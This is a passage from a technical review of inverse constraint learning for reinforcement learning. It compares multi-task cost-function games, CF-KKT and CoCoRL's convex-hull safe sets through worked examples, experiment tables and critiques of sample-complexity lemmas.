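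3. It pools the policies from all tasks and all rounds so far, and chooses the remaining cost function that best separates them from the experts:
$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi_j^k,c)-J(\pi_E^k,c)\big]-R(c),$$
where $R$ is the regularising term that limits changes between rounds.
4. After the last round, it returns the cost function that does best on held-out data.

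In the single-task version, the threshold equals the expert's own cost. A new task has no expert whose cost could set the threshold, so Kim and colleagues set it to zero for every task and assume that the experts meet it on average.

The robot's floor shows why the algorithm needs to discard some cost functions before it starts. In the first round, with no constraint, the learner for the first task takes the shortcut through A and B, while the expert takes the detour. In the second task, learner and expert both go through B. Over the two tasks, the learners visit A and B each once more than the experts do, so the pooled update alone would put a cost on both. But the algorithm has already discarded every cost function that puts a cost on B, because the second expert crosses B and costs on this floor are never negative. It therefore puts the cost on A. In the next round the first learner takes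 the detour, and both learners match their experts. C gets a cost only if the learners explore at random and sometimes enter it.

In the experiments, the cost function is a neural network, and a softer rule replaces the strict discarding of candidates. Kim and colleagues explain in an appendix that they train the network to output 1 for states that learners visit and −1 for states that experts visit, with the output confined to the range from 0 to 1. They treat an average output above 0.5 as forbidden. If the network fitted each cell separately, a cell with $n$ learner visits and $m$ expert visits would get the average target $(n-m)/(n+m)$, which exceeds 0.5 when $n>3m$. After the first round on the robot's floor, A has one learner visit and no expert visits, so its target is 1. B has two learner visits and one expert visit, so its target is one third and it stays open. But a safe cell that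 experts rarely cross could still become a false hazard if learners go there often enough.

### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues tested the multi-task algorithm in the maze where their single-task network had learned false walls. The maze is a 10 by 10 grid of cells. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, can walk through the walls but incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside one. There are ten tasks, each with a different cell in the right-hand column as its goal. In each task, the robot starts at the top left or bottom left and earns more reward the closer it is to the goal.

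The paper prints the learned maps cell by cell, so we can count the errors. The true maze has 36 wall cells and 64 free ones. All four learned maps include every true wall, so they have no missed hazards, but they differ greatly in false ones:

| How the learner used the demonstrations | False hazards among 64 free cells | Goals marked as wall |
|---|---|---|
| One task only | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Average of ten single-task constraints | 16 | 6 of 10 |
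| Maximum of ten single-task constraints | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| One constraint trained on all ten tasks | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Averaging the ten constraints used all the data but did no better than a single task, because each network had already marked most places its own expert did not visit as walls. The lower half of the right-hand column shows this effect. The only safe way to the bottom goals runs down this column, so the number of experts who cross a cell falls from six in the fifth row to one in the tenth. On the averaged map, the cells that five or six experts cross are free, and those that four or fewer cross are walls. Averaging works like a vote, but under a hard constraint one safe expert's visit should be enough to clear a cell.

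Taking the maximum is worse still, because it keeps every false hazard from any of the ten constraints. It even closes the only passage between the left and right halves of the maze, which every expert used. The opposite rule, which forbids a cell only if all ten constraints forbid it, would fit the reasoning that a visit by any one expert suggests a cell is safe. Kim and colleagues did not include this rule in the comparison, so the experiment does not show that training one network on pooled data beats every way of combining ten separate ones.

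With pooled training, the learners matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks after a single round, and a few more rounds recovered the walls. A perfect score on 100 cells still allows small errors within a cell, and Kim and colleagues describe the recovery as approximate. The test was also favourable because the ten goals and two starts took the experts through every corridor, and the learners were given the same ten goals. For the maze, Kim and colleagues replaced the general constrained learner with a planner that chose a path over the same 10 by 10 grid, and with controllers that each moved the ant in one of four directions. The experiment shows that pooling can remove false hazards when the demonstrations cover the safe area, but not how well the full algorithm would do with harder planning problems or fewer tasks.

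### The comparison with sampling better routes

Kim and colleagues also compared their approach with their own adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method on their two single-task problems, the speed limit and the diagonal line. The table gives the error in the speed limit, whose true value is 0.75, and the error in the line's slope, whose true value is 0.5.

| Constraint and method | Error in the constraint | Reward compared with the expert | Cost compared with the expert |
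|---|---|---|---|
| Line: Kim and colleagues, 1 round | 0.052 | 569 lower | 270 lower |
| Line: Kim and colleagues, 10 rounds | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Line: adaptation of Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | 385 lower | 1,958 higher |
| Speed: Kim and colleagues, 1 round | 0.249 | 12 lower | 244 higher |
| Speed: Kim and colleagues, 10 rounds | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |
| Speed: adaptation of Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | 28 higher | 135 higher |

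After ten rounds, the game had found a better constraint than the adaptation in both problems. In the speed-limit problem, its first round did no better than the adaptation, so its advantage there came from repetition. The adaptation estimates the constraint only once, while each round of the game trains a policy against the latest constraint and uses what that policy still does to excess to see where the constraint is too loose.

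Kim and colleagues tested an adaptation of the original method, so their result does not show that the original fails on such problems. The adaptation replaces hit-and-run sampling with a policy that explores at random and keeps whichever runs beat the expert. It also replaces the integer program with the regression that Kim and colleagues use for their own constraint. This second change discards an important part of the original logic, because the integer program requires at least one forbidden state on a better route, whereas the regression pushes up the cost of every state on it. In their 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues compared their integer program with a neural network trained on the same safe and unsafe routes. The network performed poorly in the block-pushing test because it could not represent that one unsafe state is enough to make a route unsafe. The adaptation has the same weakness.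 Kim and colleagues had practical reasons for both changes, as the space of runs of over a thousand steps in thirty dimensions is too large to sample evenly, and their experts are safe only on average. But the comparison mainly shows the value of repeated rounds, and since each problem has only one task, it gives no evidence about which method combines tasks better.

### When the reward or the expert does not fit

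All these methods assume that when an expert gives up reward for no other apparent reason, the constraint is the cause. If the designer's reward leaves out something the expert cares about, the learner infers false hazards. Suppose the expert on the robot's floor avoids the shortcut because it has too many sharp turns, while the reward counts only steps. The learner will conclude that A or B is forbidden even if both are dry. The single-task guarantee of Kim and colleagues still holds, since it requires only a safe expert. The mistake does harm when a later task requires entering cells that the learner has wrongly marked as forbidden.

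Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe the same problem in a later use of the multi-task algorithm. They train a safety filter, which overrides a robot's controller only when its next action would lead to danger. Instead of a known reward, they assume a known controller that ignores safety, and they assume that the expert follows it except where it is unsafe. If the expert departs from the controller for any other reason, the algorithm can mark as forbidden the states that only the controller would have visited. In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, their filter performed about as well as one trained on the true safety labels. But Yang and Sibai designed the experts around the same controllers, so these tests did not measure what happens when the assumption fails. Shah,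 Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to avoid the assumption by inferring each expert's individual preferences together with the shared constraint.

Because Kim and colleagues also assume that all tasks have the same dynamics, their cost function can include the braking margin described earlier. The integer program of Chou and colleagues is more cautious. With optimal experts, known dynamics and a grid that lines up with the hazard, the true map always satisfies the program's conditions, so the program never marks a safe state as certainly forbidden. A cell in the braking margin stays doubtful, because every better route through it also runs into the hazard beyond. Each better route has to obey only the dynamics of its own demonstration, so in principle the program could combine demonstrations from different robots.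 Chou and colleagues tested several kinds of dynamics, but only separately.

The experts are mostly artificial. Kim and colleagues created theirs by training policies with access to the true constraint, so expert and learner had the same reward and body and similar training. In a real kitchen or on a real road, the designer would have to guess the person's reward and allow for habits and mistakes. The two studies by Chou and colleagues include a few human demonstrations, all in simulators, and both learned a less accurate constraint from these than from optimal experts. Kim and colleagues name off-road driving as a future application and add that training a constrained policy for each task in every round takes a lot of computation.

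### Unsafe examples from a learned model

CF-KKT, the counterfactual method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the 2018 idea that an algorithm can make its own unsafe examples from an expert's safe ones. Glen Chou is an author of both papers. The older method needed known dynamics, but CF-KKT uses the learned model described earlier. It tries 64 random variations of the expert's actions on each stretch of 24 steps and keeps those that score higher than the expert. The score is a variation's reward plus an estimate of what an expert could still earn from its end point, so that a quick gain that leads to a bad position does not count.

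Zhang and colleagues could check this selection in five simulated walking and running tasks, where 92 to 100 per cent of the variations it kept contained at least one real violation. The other half of the method is a set of optimality conditions that the expert's path should satisfy under the learned constraint. Both halves are necessary. The network forbade every step in a test dataset when it was trained on the variations alone, although 26 to 77 per cent of the steps were safe. It allowed too much in four of the five tasks when trained only on the optimality conditions. With both, the share of steps it allowed differed from the true share of safe steps by an average of 12 percentage points.

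On the five walking and running tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with the earlier method from the maze tests. The table gives the average number of violations in runs of 1,000 steps, and includes a test in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network's estimate of it:

| Task and constraint | Earlier method | CF-KKT, known reward | CF-KKT, estimated reward |
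|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

The last column shows how much CF-KKT depends on knowing the reward. When the reward was estimated, violations rose in all five tasks, and in two of them CF-KKT did worse than the earlier method. The optimality conditions use the slope of the reward, which is how fast it changes as the state or action changes, and a network can predict the reward well while getting its slope wrong. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to match the true slope, violations fell again, but violations in the test of joint speeds were still at 67. A designer who knew the true slope would also have little need to estimate the reward.

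CF-KKT learned each constraint in the table from 50,000 steps of safe expert behaviour, while the earlier method also used 200,000 steps that could contain violations. But to train a policy with either method's constraint, Zhang and colleagues used those additional steps too, after removing the ones that the constraint marked as unsafe. A designer who had only the safe demonstrations could learn the constraint with CF-KKT but would need another way to train the policy.

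If the form of the constraint is known, the learned dynamics model can replace the equations used in the older integer programs. Using one demonstration per system, Zhang and colleagues recovered a position limit of −2.98 for the cheetah (the true value was −3) and the exact size of an obstacle for a quadrotor. Their estimate for the ant was −2.05 instead of −3, and the ant demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well.

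Each of these environments has only one reward, so the experiments do not show how well CF-KKT would combine tasks. Generating unsafe examples should extend easily to several tasks, because the method can compare each variation with the expert under that task's own reward. But the optimality conditions in CF-KKT give the same state and action the same multiplier in every demonstration, so a multi-task version would need to let the multiplier vary by task, as Kim and colleagues do.

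## Learning a safe set when the rewards are unknown

A designer may have many recordings of safe behaviour without knowing what the people in them wanted. A recording of a car turning left shows where the driver went, but not how much the driver cared about speed or comfort. Without knowing the reward, the designer can't tell which other routes would have been better, so methods that learn from better routes that the driver didn't take cannot use the recording. Algorithms from 2026 still have this limit. CF-KKT needs a known reward to work well, and Papadopoulos and Vouros assume the learner can observe it.

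Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), avoids the comparison with better routes by relying only on the fact that every demonstrator was safe. It finds the set of behaviours that must be safe under every constraint the experts could have obeyed, rather than looking for the one they did obey. The learner can then pursue any new reward within that set.

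### Mixtures of safe behaviour

The designer first chooses some features, which are numbers that describe a state and an action, such as 1 if the robot steps on a wet cell and 0 if it doesn't. For each policy $\pi$, we add up each feature over a run and average the totals over many runs. This gives a list of expected totals, $\mathbf f(\pi)$, which we can plot as a point with one dimension per feature. Lindner and colleagues give later steps less weight, but the argument is the same without this.

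CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights $\phi_j$ for constraint $j$. A policy's expected cost is then $\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)$, and the policy is safe if this is at most the threshold $\epsilon_j$ for every $j$. Now suppose a robot tosses a coin before each run to decide which of two safe experts to copy. Its expected totals lie halfway between theirs, and so does its expected cost, which therefore cannot exceed the threshold. The same holds for any number of experts $\pi_i$ and any probabilities $\lambda_i$ of copying them:

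$$\phi_j\cdot\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\epsilon_j=\epsilon_j .$$

The points that such mixtures can reach form the convex hull of the demonstrations. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By Theorem 1 of the paper, every policy whose expected totals lie in the hull is safe. The proof doesn't depend on the rewards, the weights or the number of constraints, and the experts don't have to be good at their tasks. But they all have to be safe, because a single unsafe demonstration can extend the hull to include unsafe behaviour.

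A policy can lie in the hull without copying any expert, as long as its totals match those of some mixture of experts. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a policy that averages one wet step per run may take 100 wet steps on one run in 100.

### An example with three demonstrations

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot counts steps on wet cells and steps next to a person. The true rule, which the learner does not know, allows an average of at most 3 of each per run. Three experts with unknown goals take a quiet route, a wet route and a busy route. The table also lists three new policies the learner might consider.

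| Policy | Wet steps | Steps next to a person | Safe under the true rule | In the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet route (expert) | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Wet route (expert) | 3 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Busy route (expert) | 1 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Moderate policy | 2 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| Bold policy | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes | no |
| Careful policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no |

The hull is a triangle with the three experts at its corners. The moderate policy lies inside it, because its totals equal those of a robot that takes the wet route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

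To train a learner, CoCoRL turns each side of the triangle into a constraint. If $x$ is the number of wet steps and $y$ the number of steps next to a person, the triangle contains exactly the points with

$$x+y\le 4,\qquad -x\le -1,\qquad -y\le -1 .$$

Each inequality defines a cost and a threshold. The first assigns a cost of 1 to every wet step and every step next to a person, and its threshold is 4. The second assigns a cost of −1 to every wet step, and its threshold is −1, so the robot must average at least one wet step. The third does the same for steps next to a person. By Theorem 2, a hull in any number of dimensions is equivalent to a list of such inequalities, one for each face. The result is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, except that costs can be negative, and existing algorithms can solve it for any new reward. It has three constraints while the true rule has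 only two, but this difference does no harm.

CoCoRL rejects the bold policy because its totals add up to 5. It also rejects the careful policy, which has fewer wet steps and fewer steps next to people than any expert, because the method does not assume that less of a feature is safer. For some features that assumption would be false. For example, a car that drives too slowly on a motorway is dangerous. A designer who knows that no weight is negative could accept every policy that has no more of either feature than some point in the hull. This rule would accept the careful policy but still reject the bold one.

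### Why no larger set can be guaranteed safe

The three demonstrations fit a limit of 3 steps of each kind and a limit of 4 steps in total equally well. The bold policy is safe under the first limit but unsafe under the second, so the demonstrations do not determine whether it is safe.

Corollary 1 of the paper generalises this by showing that, for every policy outside the hull, some choice of costs, thresholds and rewards makes that policy unsafe and all the demonstrations optimal. Suppose the true safe set is exactly the hull and the rewards are zero everywhere. Then every policy outside the hull is unsafe, and the demonstrations are all optimal because they are in the hull and any safe policy is optimal when rewards are zero. The hull is therefore maximal, in the sense that a learner that accepts any policy outside it accepts one that could be unsafe.

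Knowing the rewards would not enlarge the guaranteed safe set. If an expert's policy is the best in the true safe set, it is also the best in any subset that contains that policy, including the hull, so it is always possible that only the hull is safe. With known rewards, the designer can prove that more behaviour is unsafe, but to prove that more is safe, the designer has to assume something about the constraint itself, such as that no weight is negative.

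The choice of features is also a strong assumption about the constraint. If the designer counts only wet steps, the hull shrinks to the range from 1 to 3 wet steps. CoCoRL would then accept a policy with 2 wet steps and 10 steps next to people, which breaks the true rule. The theorem does not apply here because the cost also depends on steps next to people, which are not among the features. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the designer can avoid this problem by using the whole occupancy measure, which has one feature for every state-action pair. The cost is then always a weighted sum of the features, but a new policy has to match a mixture of the experts at every state and action, which leaves very little freedom in choosing it.

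### Building the hull from recordings

In practice, the designer has to estimate each expert's expected totals from a limited number of runs, so the corners of the hull are slightly wrong. Lindner and colleagues prove that with enough runs per expert, a policy in the estimated hull is unlikely to exceed any threshold by more than a chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many runs. The designer can also build a smaller hull that is safe for every possible position of the true corners within their margins of error. This takes more computation and can make the learner too cautious.

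Demonstrations that nearly coincide can create many tiny faces in the convex hull and cause numerical errors. CoCoRL therefore starts from one random demonstration and keeps adding the one farthest from the current hull, until all the others lie within a small distance of it. This also reduces the number of constraints. If the points span fewer dimensions than the space, as when three points lie on one line, CoCoRL builds the hull within the line or plane they span.

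### Tests in grid worlds

In the grid experiments, Lindner and colleagues placed the goals at random and limited how often the agent could visit certain cells, also chosen at random. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds in three settings. In the first, the new rewards came from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. In the second, the constraints stayed the same but the goals moved. In the third, the experts had moved reliably, but random actions replaced the learner's own 20 per cent of the time.

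The constraints can carry over to the last setting because costs depend on features, not on dynamics. A policy is still safe if its totals under the new dynamics fall in the old hull, but such a policy may not exist.

CoCoRL was safe in all three settings, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. Lindner and colleagues also prove that it converges this way if the experts are optimal or nearly optimal and new rewards resemble the old ones.

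They compared CoCoRL with three baselines based on inverse reinforcement learning, none of which was reliably safe. Two of them, the averaged rewards and the shared penalty with known rewards, were described earlier. The third infers a separate reward for each expert together with a shared penalty. An earlier version of the paper, from May 2023, gives more detail for 3-by-3 grids without transfer. In those grids, the two baselines that did not know the rewards were unsafe with few demonstrations. With more demonstrations they became safe but earned less reward than they could have.

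Theorem 1 guarantees safety when the expected totals are exact, so the grid results are more informative about reward than about safety. They show that the hull grew large enough to be useful in these grids.

### Tests at a road junction

The driving experiments used a four-way junction in the highway-env simulator. The agent could accelerate, brake and turn, and its goal was to turn left, turn right or go straight. Lindner and colleagues generated the demonstrations by optimising controllers for different goals and driving styles under fixed constraints on events such as crashing, leaving the road and exceeding the speed limit.

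As in the grid experiments, they tested CoCoRL with and without transfer. To test transfer to a new task, they built the hull only from demonstrations of left and right turns, then rewarded the learner for going straight. To test transfer to a new environment, they recorded the experts among very defensive drivers and placed the learner among very aggressive ones.

In all three tests, every policy that the program found in the hull was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. The baseline with known rewards often broke the constraints.

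With fewer demonstrations, the program sometimes failed to find any policy in the hull. It searched by trying random controllers and refining the best ones, and a small hull is hard to hit by chance. A single demonstration gives a hull of one point, and in four dimensions a hull has no volume unless there are at least five demonstrations. When the search failed, the program used a default controller that stopped before the junction and waited, which was safe but earned a reward of zero.

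These cases count as safe in the results, so the safety record alone is a poor measure of how useful CoCoRL is with few demonstrations. The designer also has to know in advance, from outside the method, that the default of waiting is safe, and waiting may lie outside the hull, just as the careful policy does. Waiting would not work as a default on a motorway, where a stationary car is a hazard. The evidence is also more limited than for the grids, with five random seeds and no human drivers.

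### Does the learner only replay old behaviour?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant and acknowledge that not needing the rewards is an advantage. But they object that it forces the learner to "replay previous expert behavior", so it cannot generalise in a meaningful way and may do extremely badly on a new task. In their survey, Liu and colleagues similarly say that the method requires the learner to act as a combination of the demonstrated trajectories. They call the inferred constraint pessimistic, in contrast to a minimal constraint, which forbids only what is needed to explain the experts.

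The objection is correct if the reward depends only on the features used to build the hull. Suppose that in a new task, wet cells lie on shortcuts, so each wet step is worth 2 points, and each step next to a person is worth 1. The quiet route earns 3 points, the wet route 7 and the busy route 5. A mixture earns a weighted average of these, so no policy in the triangle can earn more than 7, and the learner does best by copying the expert on the wet route. The bold policy is safe and would earn 7.5, but the learner is not allowed to use it.

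The learner can do more than replay the experts' behaviour if the reward also depends on something that the hull leaves out. At the junction, Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four features, which all record unsafe events and don't include the driver's goal. The learner could therefore go straight, as long as its average number of each unsafe event matched a mixture of the experts' averages. The experts had only turned left or right, so the learner was not replaying their behaviour. The May 2023 version, to which Kim and colleagues were responding, already included this test. CoCoRL also trained a new policy in the test with aggressive drivers, where a replayed policy would have driven as an expert did among defensive drivers.

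The learner could generalise this way because the designers had decided that the four features covered everything relevant to safety. If the road ahead crossed a tram line that turning cars never reach, and no feature recorded trams, CoCoRL could accept a policy that drives in front of a tram.

To generalise, Kim and colleagues also need to know the demonstrated rewards and a class of candidate cost functions that contains the true one. The argument about maximality shows that the rewards alone cannot justify leaving the hull, so any guarantee outside it has to come from the class. A small, correct class can be a great advantage. If their learner were given that the robot's rule is a separate limit of 3 on each feature, it could use the bold policy, whereas CoCoRL could not. But if the class is wrong and the limit is really 4 steps in total, the same policy is unsafe.

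The two methods also offer different guarantees. Kim and colleagues bound the average cost over tasks drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, and also bound the loss of reward. CoCoRL's safety guarantee holds for each task separately, even an unusual one, but it has no guarantee about reward if the demonstrations are few or the new task is unlike them. Kim and colleagues' criticism is correct on this point, and the car that waits at the junction is an example. However, their own maze experiment used only goals that the experts had demonstrated, whereas Lindner and colleagues tested transfer to new goals in the grids and at the junction.

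### From hulls to labelled examples

CoCoRL becomes impractical when there are many features. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, point out that its hull algorithm's running time can grow as $N^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $N$ points and $d$ features. For 200 demonstrations, this is 40,000 with four features but about $10^{23}$ with twenty. Chen and Krause also worked on CoCoRL. Their 2025 paper with As applies the same geometry to the internal activations of language models, which have far too many dimensions to compute a hull.

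Their method, SaP, therefore learns the faces from examples of text that people or tests labelled safe or unsafe. It adjusts a fixed number of flat faces until the safe examples lie inside all of them and each unsafe example lies outside at least one. While the model writes, a second procedure checks its activations and, if they fall outside, moves them back inside with as small a change as possible. In tests on three models, SaP reduced the success rate of attacks meant to elicit harmful text more than most other defences did, and the models kept their scores on a general knowledge test.

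SaP lacks CoCoRL's guarantee because a region drawn between labelled examples can include unsafe points that no example covered. Its faces classified 84 to 91 per cent of test examples correctly, depending on the model, compared with 88 to 97 per cent for an ordinary neural network of similar size. SaP also needs unsafe examples, which are easier to collect for text than for cars. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examines whether flat faces are the best shape for such a region. In its experiments, the learned boundary converged to two planes, which suggests that a few flat faces may be enough for this kind of classification.

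## How many tasks are enough

The number of tasks a learner needs depends on what the designer wants to guarantee. The strictest aim is identification, which means knowing the constraint well enough to judge every policy, including policies that no demonstrated task made attractive. A weaker aim is safety on average over new tasks from the same source as the demonstrated ones. On the robot's floor, identification requires learning whether C is forbidden. A learner can be safe on average without knowing this if few tasks make the route through C worth taking.

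Kim and colleagues prove a result for each aim. They consider identification too strong a goal because it requires estimating the cost in every state, even states that no reward would lead the learner to enter.

### Identifying the constraint everywhere

Their result on identification, Lemma 3.2, treats each expert's occupancy measure as a point in a space with $|S||A|$ dimensions, one for each pair of a state and an action. A soft constraint is a flat boundary in this space, with the safe policies on one side. Since it takes $d$ points to fix a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, the lemma requires $|S||A|$ distinct optimal experts, and none of their occupancy measures may be a mixture of the others. Each must also lie in the relative interior of the set of possible occupancy measures, which means that the expert takes every action in every reachable state at least occasionally. By the lemma,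 the true cost is then the only one, up to scaling, that is perpendicular to all the differences between the experts' occupancy measures. The maze's grid, with 100 cells and four directions of movement, would require 400 experts.

The lemma cannot hold as stated, and its wording is the same in the preprint and the published version. Kim and colleagues scale each occupancy measure to sum to 1, so the difference between any two sums to 0. A cost that is the same for every state and action is therefore perpendicular to all such differences. If only one cost has this property, it must be the constant one, under which every policy has the same cost.

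The smallest case is the earlier one-state example, where the budget allows action $b$ up to half the time. There are two state-action pairs, so the lemma calls for two distinct experts on the boundary. But only one policy is on the boundary, the one that chooses each action half the time, and one expert who uses it is enough. That expert shows where the boundary lies, and since the expert could earn more reward by choosing $b$ more often, doing so must be unsafe.

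Many other costs are equally impossible to rule out. Suppose later steps count less by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, as in the work of Lindner and colleagues. Every occupancy measure then satisfies one flow equation for each state $s$:

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

Here $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving there after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. In other words, a robot can be in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. These $|S|$ equations leave occupancy measures free to vary in only $|S||A|-|S|$ directions. They also let us change the cost without changing any comparison between policies. We can pick any number $h(s)$ for each state and set

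$$c'(s,a)=c(s,a)+h(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s').$$

On average, the amount subtracted at one step cancels the amount added at the next, so only the amount for the starting state remains. Every policy's expected total cost therefore changes by the same $\sum_s\mu_0(s)h(s)$. Policies rank the same under both costs, and if we move the threshold by that amount too, the same policies are allowed. No number of tasks could distinguish the two costs, and there is no need to distinguish them while the dynamics stay the same. Under new dynamics, however, the amounts may no longer cancel, and a policy that is safe under one cost can be unsafe under the other.

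We can therefore identify at most the boundary among policies that the robot can carry out. Identifying it takes $|S|(|A|-1)$ experts on the boundary with linearly independent occupancy measures, or 300 on the maze's grid. The lemma's condition on mixtures is too weak to ensure independence. For example, no corner of a square is a mixture of the other three, but all four lie in one plane.

### Why the constraint has to bind

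The relative interior condition causes a second difficulty. An expert who takes every action some of the time could shift its behaviour slightly in any direction that leaves its total cost unchanged. If any such shift raised its reward, the expert would not be optimal, so all policies with the same cost must earn the same reward. This is possible only if the reward is a multiple of the cost, apart from a change like the one involving $h$. Every task would then reward the same thing, and the experts would differ only in how they break ties. The condition also excludes hard constraints, because an expert who takes every action some of the time will sometimes step on each reachable hazard.

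A more useful condition appears just before the lemma, where Kim and colleagues require that some other policy earns more than the expert. This makes the constraint binding. If an optimal expert with one soft constraint had budget left over, it could mix in a little of the better policy and earn more. In a binding task it must therefore spend the whole budget, which gives one equation for the unknown cost:

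$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,c(s,a)=\epsilon .$$

A designer who knows the reward can check whether a task is binding by comparing the expert's reward with the highest reward any policy could earn. If experts behave alike in two tasks, both tasks give the same equation. Ten deliveries to different parts of a building may therefore add ten equations, compared with only one from a thousand deliveries along the same corridor.

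Hard constraints need far fewer tasks, because every visit by an expert shows that a cell is allowed. A run through 20 cells gives 20 equations instead of one. This helps explain how ten tasks could reveal the maze's walls when the general count is 300 tasks.

### Safe on average over new tasks

For the weaker aim, Kim and colleagues assume that tasks are independent random draws from a fixed distribution. The designer needs enough tasks as well as enough recordings of each. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) separates these two requirements by considering a learner that matches its teacher exactly on every training task. More recordings of those tasks cannot improve this learner, but it may still behave differently from the teacher on a new task.

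Lemma 3.3 deals with the number of tasks. For a candidate cost $c$, let $V(c)$ be the average amount by which a learner trained under $c$ exceeds the expert's cost, measured with $c$ itself. The average runs over all tasks in the distribution, but the designer can compute it only for the $K$ demonstrated ones. The lemma gives the $K$ at which this estimate is within an error $e$ of $V(c)$ for every candidate at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With the constants from its proof, the condition is

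$$K\ \ge\ \frac{(2T)^2}{2e^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

where $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps in a run, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the horizon, this is $200\times\ln 40{,}000$, or about 2,100 tasks. The maze experiment used ten.

| Candidate constraints | Error as a share of the horizon | Tasks needed |
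|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 per cent | 2,100 |
| 1 million | 10 per cent | 3,500 |
| $2^{100}$ (every map of 100 cells) | 10 per cent | 14,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | 212,000 |

The number of tasks needed grows slowly with the number of candidates but quickly with the precision the designer wants. It does not depend directly on the number of states. These figures assume costs between 0 and 1. The paper also allows costs down to −1, which doubles the range of possible differences and raises the first figure to about 8,500. With ten tasks and 1,000 candidates, the lemma allows an error of about 1.5 times the horizon. No learner could exceed an expert's cost by that much, so the lemma guarantees nothing about the maze experiment.

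Theorem 3.5 turns the lemma into a guarantee about behaviour. It assumes that the experts' true cost is at most zero on average and that every candidate cost allows at least one policy. Let $\alpha=e/T$ be the error as a share of the horizon, and let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average regret of the constraint side, as in the single-task theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the cost functions found during training leads to policies $\pi_\tau$ for new tasks $\tau$ with

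$$\mathbb E_\tau\big[J(\pi_\tau,c^*)-J(\pi_E^\tau,c^*)\big]\le\bar\epsilon T+3\alpha T,\qquad \mathbb E_\tau\big[J(\pi_\tau,r_\tau)-J(\pi_E^\tau,r_\tau)\big]\ge-2\alpha T .$$

The guarantee is weak even with 2,100 tasks and zero regret. In runs of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each step on a hazard, the learner could still average 300 more steps on hazards than the experts. Reducing this limit to ten steps would take about 1.9 million tasks.

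The proof of the safety guarantee also has a gap. It assumes that a learner whose total cost is at or below zero never has a higher cost than the expert. But if costs can be negative, a cautious expert may have a total cost of −5 while the learner has a total of 0. The learner is safe, but its cost exceeds the expert's by 5, even if it knows the true cost. This cannot happen if costs are never negative, because every policy that meets a threshold of zero then has a total cost of exactly zero.

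The theorem's large number of tasks comes from the safety guarantee, and the reward guarantee needs far fewer. The learner can earn less than the expert only if the learned constraint forbids what the expert does in the new task. A candidate constraint that would forbid the expert's behaviour in more than a tenth of all tasks has a probability below $0.9^K$ of passing the algorithm's initial check against $K$ demonstrations. With 1,000 such candidates, the chance that any passes is below $1{,}000\times0.9^K$, which drops under 5 per cent at 94 tasks.

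### Demonstrations for the safe hull

CoCoRL, the hull method of Lindner and colleagues, is safe from the first demonstration if the experts are safe and the designer knows the experts' expected totals. Further demonstrations only increase the reward the learner can get. Theorem 3 gives the number of demonstrations after which the learner has at most a chance $\delta$ of falling short of the best safe reward on a new task from the same distribution. It assumes that the experts are optimal and that rewards are weighted sums of the same features as the costs.

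Under these assumptions, each task's best policy lies at a corner of the true safe set, apart from ties. If an earlier expert has demonstrated the corner that is best for the new task, the hull contains it and the learner loses nothing. For a safe set with $N$ corners, the theorem asks for

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-\delta/N)}$$

demonstrations. With 100 corners and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is about 15,200.

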